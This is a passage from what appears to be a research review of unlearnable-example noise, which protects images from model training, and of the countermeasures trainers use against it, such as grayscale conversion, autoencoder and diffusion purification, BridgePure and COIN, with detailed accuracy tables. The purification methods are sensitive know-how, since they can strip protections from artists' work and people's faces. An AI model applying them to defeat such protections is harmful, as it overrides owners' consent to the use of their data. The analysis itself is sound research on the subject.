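Flickr8k has 6,000 training images, Flickr30k has 29,000, and the COCO split in the MEM tests has 82,783. Even the COCO split is only about 1/4,800 the size of the original CLIP's training set of 400 million pairs. He and colleagues' largest dataset, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has about 131,700 images. Models trained on so little data are weak even without noise. Hit@10 on clean Flickr8k, for example, is about 20.

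The share of protected data is a bigger problem than the size. The main CLIP tests of MEM and T2UE protected every training pair, and neither paper mixed protected pairs with clean ones in CLIP training. Someone who posts 1,000 protected photographs would supply 0.00025% of a dataset of 400 million. Unlearnable noise is harder to make effective than a backdoor because the model can learn the content the noise is meant to hide from the clean pairs. At realistic shares, these methods are unlikely to damage the model as a whole. They might still keep it from learning a particular person's name or face, but the CLIP tests do not measure this when everyone else's data is clean.

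### Finetuning large vision-language models

Work in 2026 has moved from pretraining to finetuning, where an owner's data can be a much larger share of the training data. But finetuning starts from a pretrained model, which makes the noise less effective, as Li and colleagues found with classifiers.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, try to overcome this in models that answer questions about images. Their method, MMGuard, adds faint noise to the image and a short trigger to the question, then minimizes

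λ₁·(training loss) + λ₂·(binding loss)

While the model produces its answer, one version of the binding loss draws its attention toward the trigger and the parts of the image with the most noise. The other version only pushes attention away from where it would go on clean data. Both are meant to make the model rely on signals that will be missing later.

When Zhao and colleagues computed the noise with the same model that the trainer finetuned, accuracy after finetuning was often about the same as before. On five models they had not used to compute the noise, accuracy was typically three to seven points lower than after finetuning on clean data. For example, clean data raised Llama-3.2-11B-Vision from 14.5% to 82.0% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. With the first version of MMGuard, it still reached 76.0%. Ordinary image noise was less reliable and sometimes improved accuracy.

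Protecting 1,500 samples took 53 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, far longer per sample than T2UE takes. Zhao and colleagues also finetuned on mixtures of protected and clean data, and accuracy was nearly always lower than after finetuning on clean data alone. That comparison does not show whether the protected samples lowered accuracy, because the mixtures also contained fewer clean samples.

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, change the caption and leave the image unaltered. They finetuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs of Donald Trump and measured how often the model identified him. With 100 photographs, it identified him 97% of the time after clean training, 95% with error-minimizing noise and 98% with MEM. When they removed Trump's name from the captions and added Joe Biden's, identification fell to 0% with 20 or more photographs. Combining these captions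 with image noise greatly weakened the protection, and identification rose to 81.5% with 100 photographs.

The altered captions had a similar effect on other celebrities, reducing identification to zero in 10 of 11 pairings. Yi and colleagues say that the captions remain factually accurate, but a caption that mentions only Biden beside a picture of Trump is at best misleading. They also did not test captions that leave out the name. That control would show whether the false association matters or whether removing the correct name is enough to prevent identification.

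## How trainers recover the data behind unlearnable noise

In most tests of unlearnable noise, the trainer does nothing to counter it. A trainer who suspects noise can use a training method that resists it or clean the images first.

### Noticing the noise

The trainer may not notice the noise at first, because people usually check a model on images held back from the same dataset. Those images carry the noise too, so the accuracy looks excellent. Zhu, Yu and Gao proposed two simple tests in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2024).

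One test is to train a two-layer network on the data and measure its training accuracy. Accuracy was 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10. It rose to 99.77% when every image had error-minimizing noise, because the noise is much simpler than the photographs. Zhu and colleagues flag any dataset that scores above 70%. This threshold could give false alarms on easy data such as handwritten digits, which a small network classifies well without any noise.

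The other test adds 0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trains a larger network on the shifted images. It then measures the network's accuracy on unshifted images. The shift destroys much of what a network would learn from a photograph but hardly affects what it learns from the noise. Accuracy was 100% when the data had error-minimizing noise and 42.12% when it had none. A version that subtracts 0.5 still detected all five kinds of noise tested when only 60% of the images had it. At 20% it missed four of the five, but noise on so few images does little harm.

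### How large the trainer's budget must be

Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise the loss, needs no clean data. Finding the alteration often takes ten extra gradient computations per step, so training uses roughly ten times as much compute.

The method works only if the trainer allows large enough changes. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to 8/255. They left out the usual cropping and flipping, so all the accuracies are lower.

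| Trainer's budget | Accuracy with error-minimizing noise | Accuracy with robust error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.09% | 25.30% |
| 2/255 | 10.13% | 28.50% |
| 3/255 | 18.64% | 33.74% |
| 4/255 | 69.92% | 46.01% |
| 6/255 | 76.53% | 76.69% |
| 8/255 | 72.13% | 72.19% |
| 16/255 | 61.70% | 53.34% |

Accuracy falls again at large budgets because adversarial training then costs accuracy on any data.

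Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that noise must fail once the trainer's budget is at least as large as the owner's. The trainer's changes can then cancel the noise completely. They add a bound in the other direction. If

exp(−dε²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

then class-wise noise of at most 4ε exists that survives adversarial training with a budget of ε. Here d is the number of pixel values in an image, N the number of images and C the number of classes. "Survives" means that a linear model can still classify every image, whatever changes the trainer makes within the budget.

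They present the table as confirmation, since budgets of up to a quarter of the noise's size had almost no effect. But for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, the condition holds only if ε is at least about 48/255. The noise could then be as large as 194/255, which would be easy to see. The theorem therefore does not explain results for faint noise on small images.

They also prove that if noise of size ε makes a dataset linearly separable, then noise of size ε + η exists that survives a training budget of η. Error-minimizing noise of 4/255 lets a linear model fit 99.87% of CIFAR-10. Noise of 8/255 could therefore, in principle, survive a training budget of nearly 4/255, which is about where the accuracies in the table begin to recover.

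### Noise built to survive adversarial training

Fu and colleagues included the trainer's search in the computation of the noise. Their robust error-minimizing noise comes from solving

min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵘ of E_t [ max over δᵃ of ℓ(f(t(x + δᵘ) + δᵃ; θ), y) ] ]

where δᵘ is the owner's noise, δᵃ is the change an adversarial trainer would make, and E_t is an average over random transformations t, such as crops. The innermost step imitates the trainer by raising the loss. The middle step looks for noise that keeps the loss low anyway, and the outer step trains the surrogate model f. The owner's budget must be larger than the trainer's, or the trainer's changes can cancel the noise.

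The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The owner's noise is at most 8/255. Fu and colleagues computed the robust version of the noise by assuming that the trainer would use adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Trainer's budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
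| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

The robust noise depends on the random transformations to work. Without them, accuracy at a training budget of 2/255 was 91.76%, almost as high as on clean data. The robust noise also failed on one of the five networks, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 83.27% on clean data.

Protection was even weaker when only some of the images carried the noise. When 80% of the images carried robust noise and the trainer's budget was 4/255, adding the protected images to the clean ones raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%. At a budget of 2/255, adding them did not raise accuracy.

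Fu and colleagues tested budgets only up to 4/255, but a trainer can use a larger one. Wang and colleagues, who developed BridgePure, used a budget of 8/255 and measured 85.47% accuracy with robust noise, slightly more than the 83.86% with ordinary error-minimizing noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* lists only 49.2% for adversarial training on robust noise. That is close to Fu and colleagues' result at 4/255, so the trainer's budget was probably smaller than 8/255.

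### Grayscale and JPEG compression

Image shortcut squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed in 2023, needs no extra data and almost no computation. The trainer converts the images to grayscale, compresses them heavily as JPEGs or reduces the number of color levels. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* compares the three operations on CIFAR-10. "Block noise" is the synthetic noise made of faint 8×8 blocks.

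| Noise | No countermeasure | Fewer color levels | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 85.4% |
| Error-minimizing | 21.2% | 36.5% | 93.0% | 81.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 20.5% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Block noise | 15.0% | 66.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |

Grayscale conversion removes nearly all the effect of error-minimizing noise, including the version that withstood weak adversarial training. JPEG compression works about equally well on all three kinds of noise but discards real detail, lowering accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 from 74.5% to 57.8%.

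Grayscale is much less reliable on other noise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, tested eight kinds on CIFAR-10 and measured average accuracies of 38.29% with grayscale and 82.64% with JPEG. A trainer who doesn't know the kind of noise can try each operation, but needs some clean labeled images to choose the best one, because images held back from the protected dataset also carry the noise.

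### Separating the noise with an autoencoder

Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one that made the block noise, developed a method that needs no clean data. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Training limits how much information the code can carry, so the reconstruction has to leave something out. The method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that estimates the noise, and minimizes

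‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ·max(KL, target)

Here x is the protected image, x̂ its reconstruction and p̂ the estimated noise. KL measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and the target sets the limit on information. The second term trains the noise decoder to reproduce what the reconstruction left out. This decoder also receives a learned vector for the image's class, which helps it reproduce patterns that images of one class share.

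Yu and colleagues explain why the noise tends to be left out. They model a feature as two bell curves, one per class, with each center r standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The feature's KL distance from a standard normal distribution lies between ½·ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½·ln(1 + r²), and grows with r. Strong shortcuts separate the classes clearly, so they have a large r and lose the most under a tight KL limit. Real network features are more complex than two bell curves, but the experiments fit the prediction.

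The cleaning takes two stages. In the first, an autoencoder with a tight limit removes most of the noise but also blurs the picture, so the trainer uses only its noise estimate, subtracting it from the image. In the second, the trainer fits a new autoencoder with a looser limit, subtracts its noise estimate too, and keeps the new autoencoder's reconstruction of the result.

| Dataset | Average accuracy with noise | After D-VAE |
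|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (eight kinds of noise) | 15.69% | 90.01% |
| CIFAR-100 (seven kinds) | 9.34% | 66.20% |
| ImageNet subset (four kinds) | 4.67% | 75.00% |

Without noise or cleaning, accuracy was 94.57% on CIFAR-10 and 77.61% on CIFAR-100. The first stage matters most for conspicuous shortcuts. Removing it lowered accuracy on images with a one-pixel shortcut from 88.95% to 51.71%.

Yu and colleagues checked the autoencoder's noise estimates by adding them to clean images and training a network on the result. With the estimates of error-minimizing noise, the network reached only 9.6% accuracy on clean test images, so the autoencoder had captured the part of the noise that prevents learning.

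### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing random noise step by step. To clean a protected photograph, the trainer adds random noise and has the model remove it along with the owner's noise. The trainer must add enough to mask the owner's noise without destroying the picture.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* handles this trade-off by repeating a mild version several times. At each removal step, the method also pulls the image toward the protected photograph, in both its pixels and the features a neural network extracts from it. The paper calls the result a "learnable example", which anyone can use for ordinary training.

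On CIFAR-10, this restored accuracy to between 90.8% and 94.0% for five kinds of noise, compared with 95.3% on clean data. On CIFAR-100, it restored accuracy to between 65.3% and 70.9%, compared with 78.8% on clean data. Against contrastive poisoning, it raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6%.

Training the diffusion model required 10,000 clean, unlabeled images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were the same test images later used to measure the classifier's accuracy, so the results could be too favorable. But a control with other images suggests the effect is small. When the CIFAR-10 training data contained error-minimizing noise, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 restored accuracy to 92.1%, and one trained only on photographs of house numbers restored it to 89.3%. The house-number model did much worse on CIFAR-100, with 52.9% accuracy.

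An owner therefore gains little from keeping the originals secret if the trainer can find other photographs, even of different things. AVATAR, an earlier diffusion method, is a less realistic threat because it was tested with a model trained on the clean originals of all 50,000 protected images, and a trainer who has those originals doesn't need to clean the protected copies.

### Learning to undo the protection from leaked pairs

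Wang and colleagues used BridgePure to undo the noise from *Unlearnable Clusters*. BridgePure learns from pairs of original and protected images, which a trainer can make if the owner's protection tool is public. Glaze, for example, is a public tool that artists use to keep image generators from imitating their style. The pairs are used to train a diffusion bridge, a model that learns a gradual path from each protected copy back to its original. The trainer can then apply the model to protected images whose originals they have never seen.

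Wang and colleagues compared BridgePure with the other methods on CIFAR-10, where training on clean data gave 94.01% accuracy. The adversarial noise in the last column is the kind Fowl and colleagues introduced.

| Countermeasure | Extra data | Error-minimizing | Robust | One-pixel | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.79% | 20.96% | 13.67% | 9.51% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | None | 83.86% | 85.47% | 9.60% | 81.82% |
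| D-VAE | None | 88.75% | 83.07% | 89.48% | 83.22% |
| Learnable examples | 10,000 images | 90.69% | 90.39% | 58.60% | 91.60% |
| BridgePure | 500 pairs | 93.64% | 84.34% | 93.31% | 86.81% |
| BridgePure | 4,000 pairs | 93.87% | 93.50% | 93.50% | 92.91% |

Adversarial training fails against the one-pixel shortcut because the owner changes that pixel by far more than the trainer's budget allows. BridgePure needed more pairs to undo robust and adversarial noise, but with 4,000 pairs it had the best result in every column.

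These figures describe a favorable case for the trainer, because Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each kind of noise. A real trainer would have to choose a setting without the test results, although the leaked originals could help if the trainer has labels for them.

BridgePure also works on faces. Error-minimizing noise had reduced recognition accuracy from 87.84% to 1.72% on photographs of 100 people from WebFace, and BridgePure restored it to 87.80% with 500 pairs. A leak that covers only some classes especially weakens the protection of those classes. On CIFAR-100 with block noise, five pairs per class raised accuracy on the leaked classes above that of clean training.

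For art, Wang and colleagues used pairs made from five or ten paintings. Image generators trained on the cleaned paintings no longer produced the irregular patterns and blocks that Glaze and another tool, Mist, had caused. They support this with sample pictures rather than a score.

They suggest that protection services check who owns an image before processing it. This would make pairs harder to obtain, but some could still leak if an owner protects a photograph that was already online.

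### Noise without a pixel limit

All these countermeasures work best when the owner adds a faint pattern to the image. CUDA instead blurs the images in each class with that class's own convolutional filter. It doesn't limit how much a pixel may change, so it degrades the picture more, but the protection is harder to remove.

In 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues presented COIN, a countermeasure designed specifically for convolution-based noise, in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*. CUDA in effect multiplies every image x of class y by the same matrix A_y, and the network learns to recognize A_y. For each pixel, COIN picks a random point up to two pixels away in each direction and replaces the pixel with a value interpolated from the four pixels nearest that point. This amounts to multiplying the image by a second, random matrix, so images of one class no longer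 share the same distortion.

The table gives average accuracies over four networks trained on images with CUDA.

| Countermeasure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.92% | 13.42% | 22.60% |
| Grayscale | 23.44% | 8.85% | 11.00% |
| JPEG | 41.65% | 30.18% | 30.18% |
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 33.85% | 36.60% |
| COIN | 72.41% | 47.41% | 37.48% |

COIN takes little compute and needs no clean data, but it recovers much less accuracy than the best methods do for ordinary noise. On the ImageNet subset, it was hardly better than adversarial training. AVATAR, the diffusion method, reached only 30.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

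Li and colleagues apply COIN only after identifying convolution-based noise. They detect it by looking for unusually dark pixels along the image edges. Their detector was right more than 85% of the time. The dark edges probably come from how the filter treats pixels beyond the border, so an owner might avoid them by filling in the border differently.

### Reversible and compression-aware noise

Some owners want to stop strangers from training on their data but let paying customers do so. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use one noise pattern per class and send the patterns to authorized users, who subtract them to restore the data. The images also carry an invisible watermark, so the owner can still prove the data is theirs if someone leaks the restored version.

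Unlearnable noise interferes with ordinary watermarks. In one test, it raised the share of wrongly read watermark bits from 0.39% to 7.51%. The method therefore trains two decoders, one for images with the noise and one for images without it. Training also simulates JPEG compression so that both the watermark and the noise survive it.

The patterns that make the data easy to restore also make it easy to attack. A trainer can largely subtract class-wise noise using one original image from each class. Wang and colleagues mainly consider the threat of a stolen key, but a trainer may not need the key. In that case, the watermark would help the owner identify a leaked copy but would not prevent training.

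In *Segue*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a noise generator for face photographs against distortions that included blurring and adversarial training. They report that the noise resists JPEG compression and adversarial training. With photographs of ten people, it reduced recognition accuracy to 11.50%, close to guessing, while the best earlier method left it at 20.50%. Researchers can train a generator against distortions they anticipate, but its noise may still fail against a new purification method.

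### What a certificate covers

Certified noise is meant to provide a guarantee rather than just pass a set of tests. Derui Wang and colleagues presented one such method, PUE, in 2025. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a study of how learnable protected data remains when a model's parameters are uncertain or a trainer tries to recover useful ones. They class it as a white-box method, which in their scheme means that the owner builds and checks the protection with access to the target model, which an owner of photographs rarely has.

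A guarantee about parameters covers training on the data as released. It does not necessarily hold if the trainer first converts the images to grayscale or cleans them with a diffusion model, because the training data is then different. To cover purification, a certificate would have to include every operation the trainer might apply to the images, including ones not yet invented.

### Protecting once, attacking later

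In 2022, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that trainers have a timing advantage in face recognition, because people protect a photograph once, while a trainer can store it and wait for a better model. Zhang and colleagues extend the point to visual data in general, because an owner cannot optimize the noise again after releasing the data.

The history of noise on ordinary object photographs supports the wider claim. These are results on CIFAR-10.

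| Noise | What it withstood | What later recovered the data |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing (2021) | Cutout and CutMix | Grayscale (2023), 93.0% |
| Robust error-minimizing (2022) | Adversarial training up to 4/255 | Grayscale (2023), 92.8% |
| One-pixel shortcut (2022) | Adversarial training at 8/255 | D-VAE (2024), 88.95% |
| Convolution-based (2023) | Compression and adversarial training, in large part | COIN (2025), 72.41% |

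The noise also has to withstand every training method, because the trainer needs only one that works. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, EntF, a kind of noise designed to counter adversarial training, left accuracy at 73.61% under that training. But normal training on the same images reached 83.10%, and training with stronger augmentation reached 90.84%.

However, some data becomes less useful while a trainer waits. A face identifies the same person for many years, but this season's product photographs may be of little use in three years. There is also less evidence outside image classification. Diffusion cleaning has undone noise made for contrastive learning, and JPEG compression recovered more than half of the lost score in UnSeg's segmentation test. But the main papers on unlearnable time series and on CLIP's image and caption pairs tested no purification, so the asymmetry is plausible but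 not demonstrated for those kinds of data.

Few published protections claim to resist purification, in which the trainer cleans the images. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues grade 48 unlearnable methods, including those that protect art and faces from image generators. They list three as resistant to purification: IRP, which exploits imperfections in image restoration, and StyleGuard and AntiPure, which protect against generators. They place 25 in the lowest category, "Non-Adaptive", including error-minimizing noise, *Unlearnable Clusters*, UnSeg, MEM and T2UE. BAIT, from 2026, addresses pretrained networks, but they do not list it as resistant to purification.

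Among the methods with detailed results here, convolution-based noise has held up best, especially on larger images. This may be partly because it has not faced stronger tests. Wang and colleagues did not include it among the 14 kinds of noise they tested BridgePure on, and it seems a model could learn to reverse a fixed blur for each class from pairs of clean and protected images.

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much extra data, computation and access a trainer needs to recover a usable model, rather than only whether the noise prevents learning. A trainer can overcome error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10 by converting the images to grayscale. Adversarial noise requires more, since BridgePure needed 4,000 pairs to bring accuracy within about a percentage point of training on clean data.
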